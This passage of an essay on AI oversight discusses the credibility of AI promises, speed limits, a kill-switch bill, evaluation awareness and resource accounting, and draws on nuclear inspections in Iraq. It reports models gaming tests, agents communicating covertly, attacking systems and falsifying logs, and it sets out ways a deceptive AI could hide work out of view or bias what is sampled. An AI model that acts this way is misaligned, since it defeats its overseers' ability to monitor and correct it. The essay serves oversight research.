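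Patell and Guest describe two problems that would be at least as serious with an AI. First, a penalty that looks enormous today may later be trivial to an actor that has become far more powerful. Second, intentions change. A country can elect a new government, and a company can retrain its AI or replace it with a version that has different intentions.

Patell and Guest suggest some unusual remedies. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that work only in certain places or only after an attack, or connect its military data centres to a switch that cuts their power if it strikes first. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to these measures today. The chip measure has the closest parallel for an AI running a grid, since officials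 could insist that the AI run only in buildings they control. That would constrain the AI only if it had no copies elsewhere.

But partial reassurance may be enough. Adversaries need less reassurance to refrain from starting a war if they doubt that the United States will ever gain such power or would use it against them. Similarly, officials can accept more doubt about an AI if they can still run the grid by hand.

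### Would an AI keep its promise?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject agreements with a future superintelligence altogether. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. It offers humanity a share of the universe if people let it grow.

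One argument for doubting a superintelligence's promises is that it would have no sense of honour. People evolved a dislike of cheating because a good reputation was useful among neighbours who dealt with each other repeatedly, and AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even people often break their word to those who can't hit back, as European colonists did when they took land they had promised to Native Americans. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its promises, because nobody could punish it.

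The AI might still be able to bind itself, but people couldn't tell whether it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to that of someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and only the seller knows which. The buyer should accept only if the chance that it works is above 80 percent. An official who was 75 percent sure of an AI's honesty would have to refuse a deal on those terms. If the AI offered tools for checking its honesty, people would have to wonder whether they could trust the tools. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about what it would want later, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at four.

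They do think that two superintelligences could make binding deals by reading each other's minds. Their institute designed a simple program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too, and proved that two such programs do cooperate. People can't read an AI's mind well enough to make such a deal with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest where people hand over power once and can't take it back. It is less convincing for an AI that people can still stop, and they accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. *Making deals with early schemers*, a post from the research group Redwood Research, makes a similar distinction. It proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves if they are too weak to take over and have no better option, but expects AIs that could take over to refuse. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*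 favors deals that both sides can complete soon and verifiably over deals that rely on long-term promises.

Human-paced limits could fit that advice, since officials could check the previous month's record before renewing an agreement each month. But this would be safe only if officials could still refuse to renew and manage without the AI.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, surveys ways AIs might make their promises credible to one another. They could inspect each other's code, build a more powerful AI to judge their honesty, vouch for each other through a chain of acquaintances, or hand a task to a delegate with different goals. The post mostly leaves aside promises to humans, and people would find most of these methods hard to use. For example, they couldn't understand the code, and they would have no more reason to trust the judge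 than to trust the AI it was judging.

Simple automatic devices look more promising because people can understand them. A driver in a game of chicken can throw the steering wheel out of the window, and everyone can see that the car will no longer swerve. But according to the post, a clever AI might arrange its surroundings in advance to escape the device. Simple devices also can't represent complicated agreements, such as a promise to leave certain decisions to elected officials.

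Officials could also rely on the AI's reputation. According to the post, this gives limited information when the stakes are rising, because most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A commenter replied that if people gave little credit for honesty in small matters, fewer deceivers would bother with it, and it would become better evidence again. Repeated early dealings with an AI could also help people arrange for many small decisions to settle the important questions. Human-paced limits could help with that, provided no single action was large enough to give the AI control.

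### Who can lift the limit?

If an AI running a power grid chooses to take 80 actions an hour, nothing holds it to that pace, and it can choose to take 125,000 an hour tomorrow. A limit that others control constrains the AI whatever its motives, for as long as they keep control.

| Kind of limit | Who can lift it? | Does it hold if the AI's intentions change? | Is keeping to it evidence of honesty? |
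|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own choice | The AI | No | Yes, if a deceiver would be less likely to make that choice |
| Slow hardware | Anyone who can move the AI to faster machines | Yes, until someone moves it | Hardly |
| Legal power to slow it | Officials and courts | Yes, while the company controls the AI | Hardly, while the law is enforced |

An AI running on slow hardware of the kind Leong proposed can't go faster, so its slowness isn't evidence of its intentions. Spence used the term "index" for such a characteristic, one that its owner can't change.

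A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would create a legal power of this kind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with over $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including the ability to slow a system's output.

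The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. Incidents would include unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and an AI hiding its actions or intentions from a monitoring system. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the government could order companies to slow their models as well as shut them down. The bill's list of possible orders doesn't mention slowing, but it allows any action proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest companies covered, 25 days at the maximum penalty would equal a year's revenue from the technology.

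This emergency power would still apply if the AI's intentions changed or a new version arrived, whereas a promise from the AI might not hold. But it applies only after an incident, so it isn't a standing limit. A grid AI could take 125,000 actions an hour for years without breaking this law. The penalties would fall on the company, so they would constrain the AI only if the company could still control it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a clever model might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that models have already been caught trying all three.

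The more effectively officials enforce a speed limit on AI, the less they learn about an AI's good faith when it complies. If every AI has to slow down, honest and deceptive ones do so equally often, so compliance doesn't change the odds that an AI is honest. That doesn't matter while the limit holds, but it will if officials later want to relax it, because they will have learned very little from ten years of enforced slowness about what the AI would do without the limit. They could loosen the limit first on work whose effects they can undo, and watch how the AI behaves. A patient deceiver would probably behave well there too, so they should keep the power to slow it down again.

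## What does slow conduct in view say about activity out of view?

A very capable AI that works slowly in a town may be doing far more on its own computers or in countries without limits. Its good behaviour in the town is evidence about this unobserved activity only if misconduct elsewhere would have had some chance of showing up in the town.

Suppose officials think there is a probability p that an AI is hiding something. If it is, they have a chance d of noticing. If they watch and notice nothing, the probability falls to

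p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

The table starts from a probability of 50 percent.

| Chance that officials would notice hidden misconduct | Probability of it after they notice nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% |

An AI could take 80 proper actions an hour on the power grid while plotting on a computer abroad. Officials who watch only the grid have almost no chance of noticing the plot, so after ten years they would be about as unsure about the AI as when they started. They could learn more if the AI's character is the same everywhere, if they can account for the computers it uses, or if its hidden work leaves traces.

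### Who chooses the sample

A tax inspector who picks fifty of a restaurant's receipts at random learns something about the rest, but learns very little if the owner picks them. Similarly, officials who examine a random 5 percent of an AI's actions have a 40 percent chance of catching at least one of ten breaches, by the sampling formula for records. If the AI chooses the 5 percent, it can leave out all ten breaches and reduce that chance to zero. It could easily do the same while showing officials 95 percent of its actions.

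Limiting an AI to a human pace can reduce the share of its work that people see. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work an hour, 100 of them in view. To meet the limit, it cuts the visible part to 1 unit and moves the other 99 out of view. People now see 0.1 percent of its work instead of 10 percent, and the AI appears to have slowed down a hundredfold even though it still does 1,000 units an hour.

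The officials may also lose the choice of which unit to study. If they only ever had time to study 1 unit, they could once have picked it at random from the 100 in view, but now the AI has picked it for them. They can now follow everything the AI does in the town, but they know less about its conduct as a whole.

The visible share also shrinks if the AI's total activity grows. If a limit of 80 actions an hour stayed the same for ten years while total activity doubled every year, people would end up seeing about a thousandth of the share they saw at the start.

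An AI can do most of its work out of view without acting in bad faith. For example, it might search for drugs at full speed in a closed laboratory and slow down around patients, and people may have asked it to work that way. But officials should at least find out whether the work an AI stops doing in front of them has ended or moved out of view.

### Would a careful AI be careful everywhere?

People often judge character from a small part of someone's life. Parents who see that a childminder is careful while they are at home assume that she is careful when they go out. The case for judging an AI this way is stronger in one respect, because the same trained model may be running both in view and out of view. Habits that a model learns in one subject can also spread to others, and careful habits might do so too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without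 warning users, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

However, Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave such answers only when a request contained a particular trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. Good behaviour in view is evidence against pervasive misalignment, but hardly any against misalignment that appears only when nobody is watching.

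Current models can often tell whether they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models a series of questions about whether each of 746 records of conversations and agents' work came from a test. In fact, 413 came from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Given one record of each type, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. Because the models were asked directly, the experiment doesn't show whether they would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

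Officials can't assume that an AI that never mentions being watched is unaware of it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models differed between test questions and ordinary requests. But when they gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed the test.

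There is also evidence that models act on this awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model often understood when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) describes an experiment from that report in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more.

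Such results have made some evaluators distrust their own tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), it said the model had recognised the scenarios as tests so often that it did not trust the model's behaviour to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues report another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

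*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 percent of its attempts at a task, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anyone who saw only the labelled attempts would have thought the model cheated about a fifth as often as it did without the label. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and its author calls it very tentative.

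Anthropic's audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, so the awareness could have made the model behave better, worse or just differently.

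Models can also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its idea of the test's purpose did matter. When they stated the correct objective or an incorrect one, success rates moved substantially in opposite directions.

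That finding is a problem for human-paced limits. Evaluators try to disguise their tests, but officials who limit an AI's speed, scale and complexity have to tell it what the limits are and where they apply. The AI therefore knows when it is in view and exactly what the officials are measuring, even if it has no skill at spotting tests. Its conduct in the town is probably the least representative evidence they could collect about its conduct elsewhere.

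An AI's behaviour can also vary when the test stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched five randomly chosen runs would have had a 29 percent chance of seeing none of those nine.

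### The agents that OpenAI thought were isolated

People can miss much of what AI agents do even when they own the machines and keep the records. In July 2026, the 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that Davenport describes communicated on a message board that the company had not approved. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research established this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

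Some agents also tampered with the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Officials who relied on an AI's own log would have to consider that the AI might have falsified it.

The investigators also had to work with a sample chosen by OpenAI, which limited them to the dates from 26 June to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using such message boards during training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July, both of which were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI provided a broader set of transcripts when the investigators pointed out gaps, but some of the agents' communication was still missing. The investigators also had so much data that they had to delegate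 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The agents do not seem to have behaved well in view in order to hide a plot against people. Most wanted to trick an automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company had not intended to release. The case is therefore weak evidence about what an AI that was patiently deceiving people would do, but much stronger evidence that a company can be wrong about how much of its agents' activity it sees. A more capable AI that was trying to hide would presumably be harder to notice.

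### Counting chips and checking what they do

Officials could try to find an AI's unobserved activity by subtraction:

unobserved activity = total activity − activity in view

If the AI's chips can do 1,000 units of work an hour and the visible work needs 1, the AI has to account for the other 999. It can't leave any of them out if officials calculate the total from chip sales and electricity meters that the AI doesn't control.

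But the total has to be very accurate. If officials know it only to within 2 percent, 20 units could be missing unnoticed, which is 20 times as much as everything they see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has the same problem with large plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

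The most detailed plans for counting AI chips come from people who want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factories, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

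A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would give countries 120 days to move their chips into declared facilities. It suggests inspectors be able to reach each facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners could not split up their chips or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.

Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would start by determining whether the chips were training a new AI or running an existing one, and they expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Inspectors could pick a recorded stretch of work and repeat it on their own machines. If the results matched, the owner's account of that stretch would probably be true.

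Small groups of chips would escape this system. An H100 might use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so 100,000 of them would use 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Sixteen would use about 22 kilowatts, no more than a small workshop. The proposed agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to do that many. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, those 16 chips could train an equally capable AI in about five months. The agreement therefore also restricts research into better methods.

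It also calls for finding old chips, even though new ones will soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The same applies to an AI's hidden activity. Officials who account for 99.9 percent of a very large total might still miss enough to matter.

The activity of an AI that was already far more capable than people would be harder to account for. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to prevent such an AI, and write that controlling the use of a dangerous AI that already existed would need more invasive measures. A far more capable AI might discover methods that needed a tenth of the computing, and so do ten times as much work as inspectors estimated. It might also exaggerate what its visible work required. If it said that running the grid took 10,000 chips when 500 would do, it could use the other 9,500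 for hidden work while they appeared to be running the grid. Officials could ask another developer's AI for a second estimate, but they would then have to trust that AI. The first AI could also use hardware that nobody counted, such as millions of home computers, or persuade people to do some of the work for it.

Hidden activity can take place within approved work. The OpenAI agents were running in an experiment the company had started, so a complete inventory of its chips would not have revealed the message board. Counting resources is more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one that shares its computers with legitimate work.

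### Traces of hidden activity

An AI can't change anything in the human domain without eventually acting there. It may need only electricity to plan, but it has to get equipment from somebody, and its influence on people shows in their decisions. Officials could look for purchases they can't explain, buildings that use too much power, or supposedly independent companies that always act together.

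Officials trying to find a hidden data centre from its electricity use would need local figures. Suppose the data centre uses 50 megawatts on a national grid that supplies 40,000. The grid may lose 6 percent of its electricity in the lines, and if the estimate of those losses is off by even half a percentage point, the error is 200 megawatts, so nobody would notice the data centre in the national figures. But at a local substation that normally supplies 100 megawatts, it would raise demand by half. If the AI under suspicion also runs the grid, officials need meters that it can't alter.

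It would help the officials if the AI acted slowly where they can see it. Suppose the price of transformers suddenly rises by 30 percent. If the grid AI takes 125,000 actions an hour, any of them might be the cause, and the officials may never find out which. If it takes 80 and the officials understand them all, they can rule those actions out and ask who else has been buying transformers. Human-paced limits make unexplained events stand out, which partly makes up for officials seeing a smaller share of the activity.

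The method is weakest against an AI whose effects look ordinary. Prices rise for many reasons, so a rise caused by an AI might not stand out. An AI that spent ten years winning over one minister might leave no evidence except a series of sensible conversations. Some hidden plans would also leave no clear trace until it was too late to stop them.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq followed the rules at its inspected nuclear sites while doing forbidden work nearby. It had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they again found all of it in place.

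Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working towards a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors did not go into those buildings because routine inspections covered only agreed points where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to visit an undeclared site.

At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq built a plant to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War but later abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. The magnets needed a lot of electricity, which Iraq supplied through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. This kept the most obvious sign of the plant's purpose out of aerial photographs.

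After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council required it to let inspectors go wherever they chose. Dust samples the inspectors took at Tuwaitha contained uranium that Iraq's declared work could not explain. A defector described the enrichment programme. In June inspectors followed a convoy of lorries near Fallujah and photographed the magnets on board while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents about the design of a weapon and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days.

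The earlier inspectors had correctly found that all the declared fuel was there. But Iraq had in effect chosen their sample. Visiting the same fuel more often, or weighing it more precisely, would not have helped them find Tarmiya.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear activity in countries that accept it. Before then, inspectors had mainly checked that declared material was all there. Under the protocol, countries must report related work even if it involves no nuclear material, such as research on enrichment or the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, and may ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. They also compare a country's declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

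Officials could seek similar powers over an AI.

| | Routine inspections before 1991 | Additional Protocol | Possible rule for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be declared | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also related research, manufacturing and exports | All its computers, copies, suppliers and paid helpers |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points at declared plants | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places to resolve questions | Any computer or company it uses, inside or outside the human domain |
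| Notice | A day to a week | A day, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting | None |

Physical traces can last a long time. In 2020 IAEA inspectors took samples at two undeclared sites in Iran and found uranium particles, apparently from work in the early 2000s. An AI, however, could move or erase a computation within seconds, so even two hours' notice would be far too long. Officials would need to keep records that the AI couldn't edit, starting before they suspected anything.

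The new inspection powers also depend on the inspected country's consent. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Iraq gave inspectors free access in 1991 only because it had lost a war, and nobody could force the same access on an AI more powerful than governments. People would have to secure the right to inspect its other activity while they could still refuse to let it run anything important.

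Broad inspections can also help a party that is hiding nothing. Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme by 2003, and in March of that year the IAEA reported that three months of new inspections had found no evidence of one. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, having argued that Iraq was still hiding weapons, as it had before. If the inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding a programme if one existed, their report should have lowered a 50 percent suspicion to 17 percent, which a count of the declared fuel could not have done.

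An honest AI would therefore have a reason to invite surprise inspections of its work outside the human domain. Inviting them would usually be better evidence of good faith than working slowly where people can see, because inspections would harm an AI with something to hide far more than an honest one. Spence's model requires such a difference for a signal to be informative. But a deceptive AI that was sure it could fool the inspectors would be just as willing to invite them.
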